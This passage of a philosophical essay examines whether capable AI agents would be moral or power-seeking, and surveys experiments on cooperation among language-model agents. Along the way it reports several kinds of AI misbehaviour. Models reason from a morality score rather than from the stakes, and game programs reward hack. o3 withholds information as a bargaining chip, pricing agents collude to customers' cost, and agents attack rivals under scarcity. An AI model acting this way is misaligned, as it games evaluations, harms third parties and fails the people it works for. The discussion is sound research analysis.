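Critics of the thesis often reply that real intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung describes an argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon: if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and it could then recognise that making paperclips is not worth destroying everything else. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that if there are objective moral values, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt them whatever its designers wanted.

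Dung answers that being able to reconsider a goal does not give an agent a motive to change it. A paperclip maximiser might write the best ethics papers in the world, but it would judge any proposed change to its goal by how many paperclips would result, and a change would usually result in fewer.

One way round this is to argue that moral knowledge motivates by itself. Dung attributes the argument to Olle Häggström:

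1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Philosophers call the third premise internalism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in this area leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

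Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is less reassuring than it looks. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, so it does not rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist will conclude only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The word "genuine" limits the claim in *Against Coercion* in the same way, since a machine that ignored moral values would not count as a genuine moral agent.

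### Petersen's argument from unclear goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of saying what a goal means. Do staples count as paperclips? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or if there is no paper left for it to hold? Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to work out its own goal. From there the argument runs:

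1. To learn a final goal, the machine needs a standard for judging candidates. That standard cannot be another goal, or it would be the real final goal.
2. Coherence can serve as the standard. The machine looks for a version of its goal that fits with its beliefs and its other aims.
3. A coherent agent's plans must fit with those of its future selves. Software can copy and merge itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor.
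4. Just as the machine directs its successors towards its own goals, its makers directed it towards theirs. Their goals therefore help determine what its goal is.
5. Other people shaped the makers' goals in the same way, so the machine ends up looking for a policy that fits everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning.

The fourth step seems the weakest, because an agent can know what someone made it for without wanting it. A daughter may know that her parents raised her to take over the farm and still live a coherent life as a dentist. Petersen also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who coherently seeks as much suffering as possible.

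Petersen accepts that the argument does not apply to a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making clips of a set size from a set alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. It is reasonable to present a long argument with an estimate like this, since five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true.

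### Understanding without concern

An amoralist understands moral claims but is not moved by them. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that the amoralists we find easiest to imagine are not wholly indifferent to others. A gangster who looks after his mother, for example, already knows what it is to act because somebody needs help. Williams thought that such a man could come to care about more people by extending this sympathy. Big has no such sympathy, and a machine might have none either.

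Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, but the evidence is mixed. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders were worse than other offenders at distinguishing harmful acts from breaches of convention. They tended to call everything seriously wrong, perhaps to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told prisoners how many acts on a list most people considered morally wrong, so that calling everything wrong would not help them. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they picked out those acts.

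These results suggest that people can know which acts others condemn while caring unusually little about the victims. They do not show that anyone combines full understanding with no concern, since psychopathy is a matter of degree. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, draws on psychopaths' cognitive deficits to suggest that moral sensitivity and other kinds of learning develop together. That may be true of human brains but not of machines. Some language models already show a similar gap in what they write. *HarvestBench* (2026) reports that models told they would be scored on morality based their reasoning on the score rather than on the animals' importance.

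### How an agent's origin matters

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A large language model learns by predicting human writing, which is full of praise, blame, promises and excuses. It would be surprising if such a model had no grasp of moral ideas.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for moral concepts inside 14 models. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it processed short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and found a distinct pattern for each concept. Models that had only learned to predict text already had these patterns, and later training changed some of the patterns. Strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the model's moral answers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also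 found separate but related moral concepts, and concluded that the relations between them reflect the statistics of the training text.

Models can inherit norms as well as concepts. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which language models often gave up a correct answer after reading that everyone else in a group had given the same wrong one. The rest of the group was only lines of text, which could not reward or punish anybody. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity because the model reproduces a habit that human communities once enforced on their members. The example also shows that models can inherit people's faults.

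Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen adds that the values of living things grew out of the need to stay alive, whereas language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users. This is a good reason to expect language models to differ from paperclip maximisers, although users can still give them bad goals. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible agents.

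Heylighen argues more generally that any intelligence without values would face too many possibilities to consider and could not tell which were relevant. But an agent could use its own goal to decide what is relevant. A chess program, for example, ignores almost everything in the world without needing any moral values.

An agent trained against a fixed reward inherits nothing comparable. Dung points out that developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, even a pointless one, and that game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the game. A program that learns alone this way meets nobody whose interests it could weigh or who could enforce a norm. Programs that learn together can come to enforce norms on each other, as the pricing algorithms did, but still without concern for anyone. Dung leaves open whether such training could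 produce an agent with broad abilities in the real world. If those abilities require learning from people, highly capable agents will probably understand morality, whether or not they care about it.

Developers train many current systems first on human text and then by rewarding certain results. This training gives good reason to expect the systems to understand moral ideas, but much weaker reason to expect them to have moral concern.

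### Whether capable agents seek power by default

An agent with no concern for others might still leave them alone. For example, a machine whose only goal was to count grains of sand would be harmless if it stayed on its beach. Bostrom doubts that it would stay there, because things such as survival, resources and keeping one's goals unchanged are useful for almost any goal. He calls this instrumental convergence.

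Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. Suppose one option leads to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later between two different outcomes. If the agent is equally likely to rank any of the three highest, it has a two in three chance of preferring the second option. If the second option offered 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 per cent. But if each option offered two different outcomes, the chance would be even, and knowing that power is useful would not help us predict the choice.

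Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents with most goals have reason to seek power, but that the claim often predicts little unless we know the agent's goals. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AI is likely to disempower humanity would have to show that many AI agents would lack such scruples, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to do this. He also points to the moral understanding of language models.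 When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because an amoralist could give the same answer. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank depend on concern for others, so they are no reassurance about an agent that lacks it.

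Dealing with others could give such an agent a reason to change its goals. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss good deals if its partners cannot trust it, so it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. It would then keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it, much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser. But it has this reason only while it needs partners, and an agent close to absolute power may not need any.

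## What experiments with AI agents show

Language models can read the rules of a game, remember what the other players did and give reasons for their choices. Researchers have therefore put them in the situations that theorists use to study cooperation, to see whether the models cooperate and whether norms appear.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several routes to cooperation. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The models played each other in four dilemmas. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example, and the second was a three-player public goods game. In the third, an investor decided whether to trust a partner to share the returns. In the fourth, two players each named a price, and the lower bidder earned a bonus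 at the other's expense. Every model was told to maximise its own points.

When they played only once, the models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, one at a time:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again and again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
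- *Reputation.* Partners change every round, and each player sees a record of what its new partner did recently.
- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator announces its plan in advance, for example to cooperate if everyone has delegated and to defect otherwise.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table gives their average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers used replicator dynamics to increase the share of whichever models earned the most.

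| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked because they made cooperating the better choice. If A and B agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But the experiment's software made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, so nobody could break an agreement. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to provide this kind of enforcement. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. The Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while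 GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

When the models played the same partner repeatedly, they achieved more than half of the possible gains without an enforcer. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, even though the models could look up each new partner's record. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, so there was little point in earning a good reputation. Payoffs fell further when Tewolde and colleagues also told the models whom a partner had refused to help, although this information should have made the partner's record easier to judge.

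When models were selected for payoff, cooperation became rarer in games played once and almost universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed the shares of the six models, so it did not test whether another strategy could invade. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms.

The models mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each explanation for 15 kinds of justification, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. Conformity to social norms and dislike of inequality almost never appeared. The models had instructions to be selfish, so this is weak evidence of what they would want otherwise. But it shows that an agent can reason its way to ethical behaviour without a moral motive, at least when somebody has set up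 the right institutions.

### Free-riding and withheld help

In an earlier experiment, the instructions did not mention any goal. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, the copies chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. If all seven used the same pot, a copy got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

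Counting anyone who contributed a quarter of its tokens or less as a free rider, the results were:

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, three reasoning settings | 9.3 to 12.6 | 0 to 30 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

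The last three rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less on average, but more reasoning did not consistently increase free-riding in o3-mini. It had no free riders at its medium setting, and its own contributions were largest at its highest setting. The four models without extended reasoning enforced cooperation mostly with rewards, whereas human players in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Rewards are less wasteful in this game, because a reward moves a token from one player to another and a punishment destroys four tokens.

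The division between reasoning and other models has not lasted. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play games only once, the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned at length. The researchers gave the models more selfish instructions, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers also suggest that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

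Free-riders gain by not contributing, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied agents that gained nothing by withholding help. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. An agent's own earnings did not depend on whether it shared, so sharing was like wearing a mask that protects only other people. Each copy was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue.

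A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 79 per cent of that, Claude Sonnet 4 65 per cent, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it understood the tasks. When software made all the requests and the models only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 per cent.

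The private reasoning that the models wrote before acting fits this diagnosis. About 39 per cent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nothing like this. Paying senders a bonus of a tenth of a task's value almost tripled o3's output.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the original version, yet its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests. Unwillingness to help does not explain this drop well. Yadav and colleagues found no clear relation between capability and performance across their eight models, although the paper's title suggests that more capable models help less. They did find that some models treated a joint project as a negotiation when neither their instructions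 nor their payoffs gave them a reason to.

### Norms over several generations

A single group playing a single game has little time to develop norms. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested older models over ten generations. In each generation, twelve copies of a model played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two copies met twice, so cooperation had to depend on what donors could see of a recipient's past behaviour. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived into the next generation, and new copies wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

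Giving increased over the generations among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. Claude's strategies became more intricate, and some considered how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. When Vallinder and Hughes let the agents spend resources to punish each other, Claude punished sparingly and earned more, but Gemini punished so much that it lost resources. Results also varied between runs of the same model. So the same rules and payoffs led to cooperation or its breakdown, depending on the model and partly on chance, as one would expect from the theory of multiple equilibria.

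Conventions form more easily when agents have no conflict of interest. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and gained points if they chose the same name for an object. Each population settled on a shared name, and different runs settled on different names, so these conventions qualify as norms under Anagnou and Salge's definition. A later study simulated much larger populations, using choice probabilities measured from real models. Above a threshold that ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, all populations that reached agreement chose the same word. The word that training had made the models slightly prefer was now the only one a group could settle on, so the convention no longer counted as a norm.

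Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated the evolution of motives as well as behaviour. Eight agents, all running GPT-5-mini, hunted, gathered, shared food, fought and had children in an imaginary prehistoric world. The instructions gave each agent one of four characters: selfish, concerned only for kin, concerned for anyone who reciprocates, or concerned for everybody. Children inherited their parents' character unchanged. The table shows the number of runs in which each character still had living members at the end:

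| Conditions | Runs | Everybody | Reciprocators | Kin | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible characters | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden characters | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over all 20 runs, agents who cared about everybody survived 12 times and selfish agents 4 times. Those who cared about everybody did best when agents' characters were hidden, because reciprocators sometimes mistook a helpful partner for a selfish one and lost an ally. The earlier result that hidden motives favour self-interest assumed that agents meet at random, whereas here the same few agents lived together and could learn about each other from experience.

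Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness, but four or eight runs per condition are weak evidence for that, and selfish agents survived as often as reciprocators when food was plentiful. The simulation also cannot show how concern for others would arise, because the researchers wrote it into the instructions. It may not even show how selfish agents behave. When food was scarce, some of them killed one another as dangerous rivals, but the language model may have been reproducing what it had learned to write about selfish characters rather than what selfish hunters would do.

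### Responding to stakes and partners

If ethical behaviour follows from the situation, agents should behave differently when the situation changes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reported that several recent models hardly responded to changes in the risk they faced. In the experiment, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund misses a target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability *p*. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by meeting the target only if *p* is above one half.

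Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed roughly 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more than the target required. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, when doing so could benefit nobody. Human groups in the original game met the target half the time when the risk was 90 per cent and never when it was 10 per cent.

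Several models could identify the choice with the higher expected payoff but kept contributing the same amount. Extreme caution might explain a steady contribution at low risk, but not at zero risk. The models seem to have contributed a fair share out of habit, triggered by the word "contribute" or the group target. A group of models with this habit looks cooperative as long as the habit suits the game.

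Huynh and colleagues also examined which models would spread if agents copied the highest earners. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often contributed nothing in the last round. Whoever gives least always ends up ahead of the others in the same group, even if the group fails. At 90 per cent risk, the groups produced by selection met the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, when the risk was moderate or high. The same pattern held for the extortioner, which did better in a population of two, and the generous agent, which did better in a large one.

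The same month, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that recent models responded strongly to their partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. On average they cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and in 18 per cent with extortionate ones. Press and Dyson expected self-interested opponents to give in to extortion, and people often do, but these models mostly refused.

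Before each game, de Melo and colleagues also told the models whether the partner had a cooperative or a competitive reputation. Cooperation averaged 62 per cent with partners described as cooperative and 42 per cent with those described as competitive. The models could evidently use a plain label, whereas the models in *CoopEval* had to work out a partner's character from a list of past moves and did it badly. Because the experimenters supplied the labels, the result doesn't show how agents would come to agree on one.

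In the last round, with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good, and was less consistent if it was bad. Claude behaved as Gauthier hoped a constrained maximiser would, but a model that simply continued its earlier behaviour would do the same.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents may learn to cooperate against others. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, price-setting algorithms learned to punish undercutting. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. The programs learned to collude using only their profits as feedback. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

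Later researchers asked whether pricing agents built on language models would do the same without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this question to work by Fish and colleagues. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a related result from 2024, in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves, again without communicating. It also describes a study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, harming the customers who relied on them.

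Such collusion may be more fragile outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because the impatient ones care less about a future price war and are more tempted to undercut. This benefits customers, but by the same reasoning, differences in patience would also make it harder to sustain cooperation that people would welcome.

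From the firms' side, these markets have gone as the derivation predicts. Agents that can affect each other have found a rule that benefits them all, and they enforce it. The customers bear the cost because the rule doesn't depend on their reactions to stay in place.

### What such experiments can prove

Anagnou and Salge object that experimenters usually decide what the agents stand to gain or lose. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible, and agents in the naming game were promised points for matching. Once a model accepts such a goal, the payoffs largely determine the results, much as theorists had already calculated. In ordinary use the goals are vaguer. A purchasing agent may be told to get a good deal while its training inclines it to help the supplier's agent too, and it has no table of payoffs for ranking the two aims.

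One sentence of instruction can greatly change how much AI agents contribute. When Huynh and colleagues told each model that only its own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution with no risk of catastrophe fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20's contribution barely changed. But when there was a real risk of catastrophe, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units under the same instruction.

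This objection is weaker against some uses of the experiments than others. The derivation starts with agents that already rank outcomes, so an experiment can fairly give them a ranking and test what happens next. *CoopEval* supports the view that an encounter alone is not enough for cooperation and that agents also need repetition or some institution. But an experiment that gives agents their goals cannot show whether they would develop concern for each other unprompted.

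A few experiments leave the goal open. In one that Anagnou and Salge discuss, agents learned only that they would die and leave the simulated world if their energy ran out. Many abandoned tasks that required crossing a deadly zone, and under extreme scarcity some of the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80 per cent. Anagnou and Salge doubt that this is a survival instinct. People write about death as something to avoid, and a model that predicts human writing will tend to avoid it too.

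A second objection is that language models were trained on what people have written about cooperation, including many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments. In the sample explanations that de Melo and colleagues published, Claude, Gemini and GPT all described their strategy as tit for tat. A model that returns favours may have worked out that this serves its interests, or it may have recognised the game and recalled the recommended strategy. Either way, its behaviour is poor evidence that agents with no human background would arrive at the same norm.

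The results also date quickly, so findings about which models are generous may not hold for the next release. None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, and the most recent ones mainly tested smaller models that are cheap to run in large numbers. In De Melo and colleagues' harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, models from the previous generation cooperated in only about 60 per cent of rounds, while the newer ones always did. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated in single plays where GPT-5.2 defected.

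Programs that learn only from rewards avoid the problem of human text. Song and colleagues, whose programs learned to judge each other, also trained an ordinary learning program for comparison. Copies of the ordinary program ended up defecting, even when the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Cooperation appeared only among programs with extra components for sharing opinions and for judging partners from experience. When Song and colleagues removed the second component, cooperation did not appear.

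These programs developed a norm that people would not recognise. In groups where every agent could gossip with every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before, and to cooperate with partners they had defected against. This looks more like taking turns than rewarding good conduct. Calvano's pricing programs, which were also not trained on text, did develop a familiar behaviour, retaliation, but each faced the same rivals repeatedly and could see every price.

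Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) write in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* that one drawback of leaving agents to learn morality entirely by themselves is that they may settle on inefficient norms. They favour combining learning with explicit moral principles, for example by adding a reward for conduct that fits a chosen moral theory. An agent trained this way may well treat others better, but its designers will have chosen the moral theory before it interacts with other agents.
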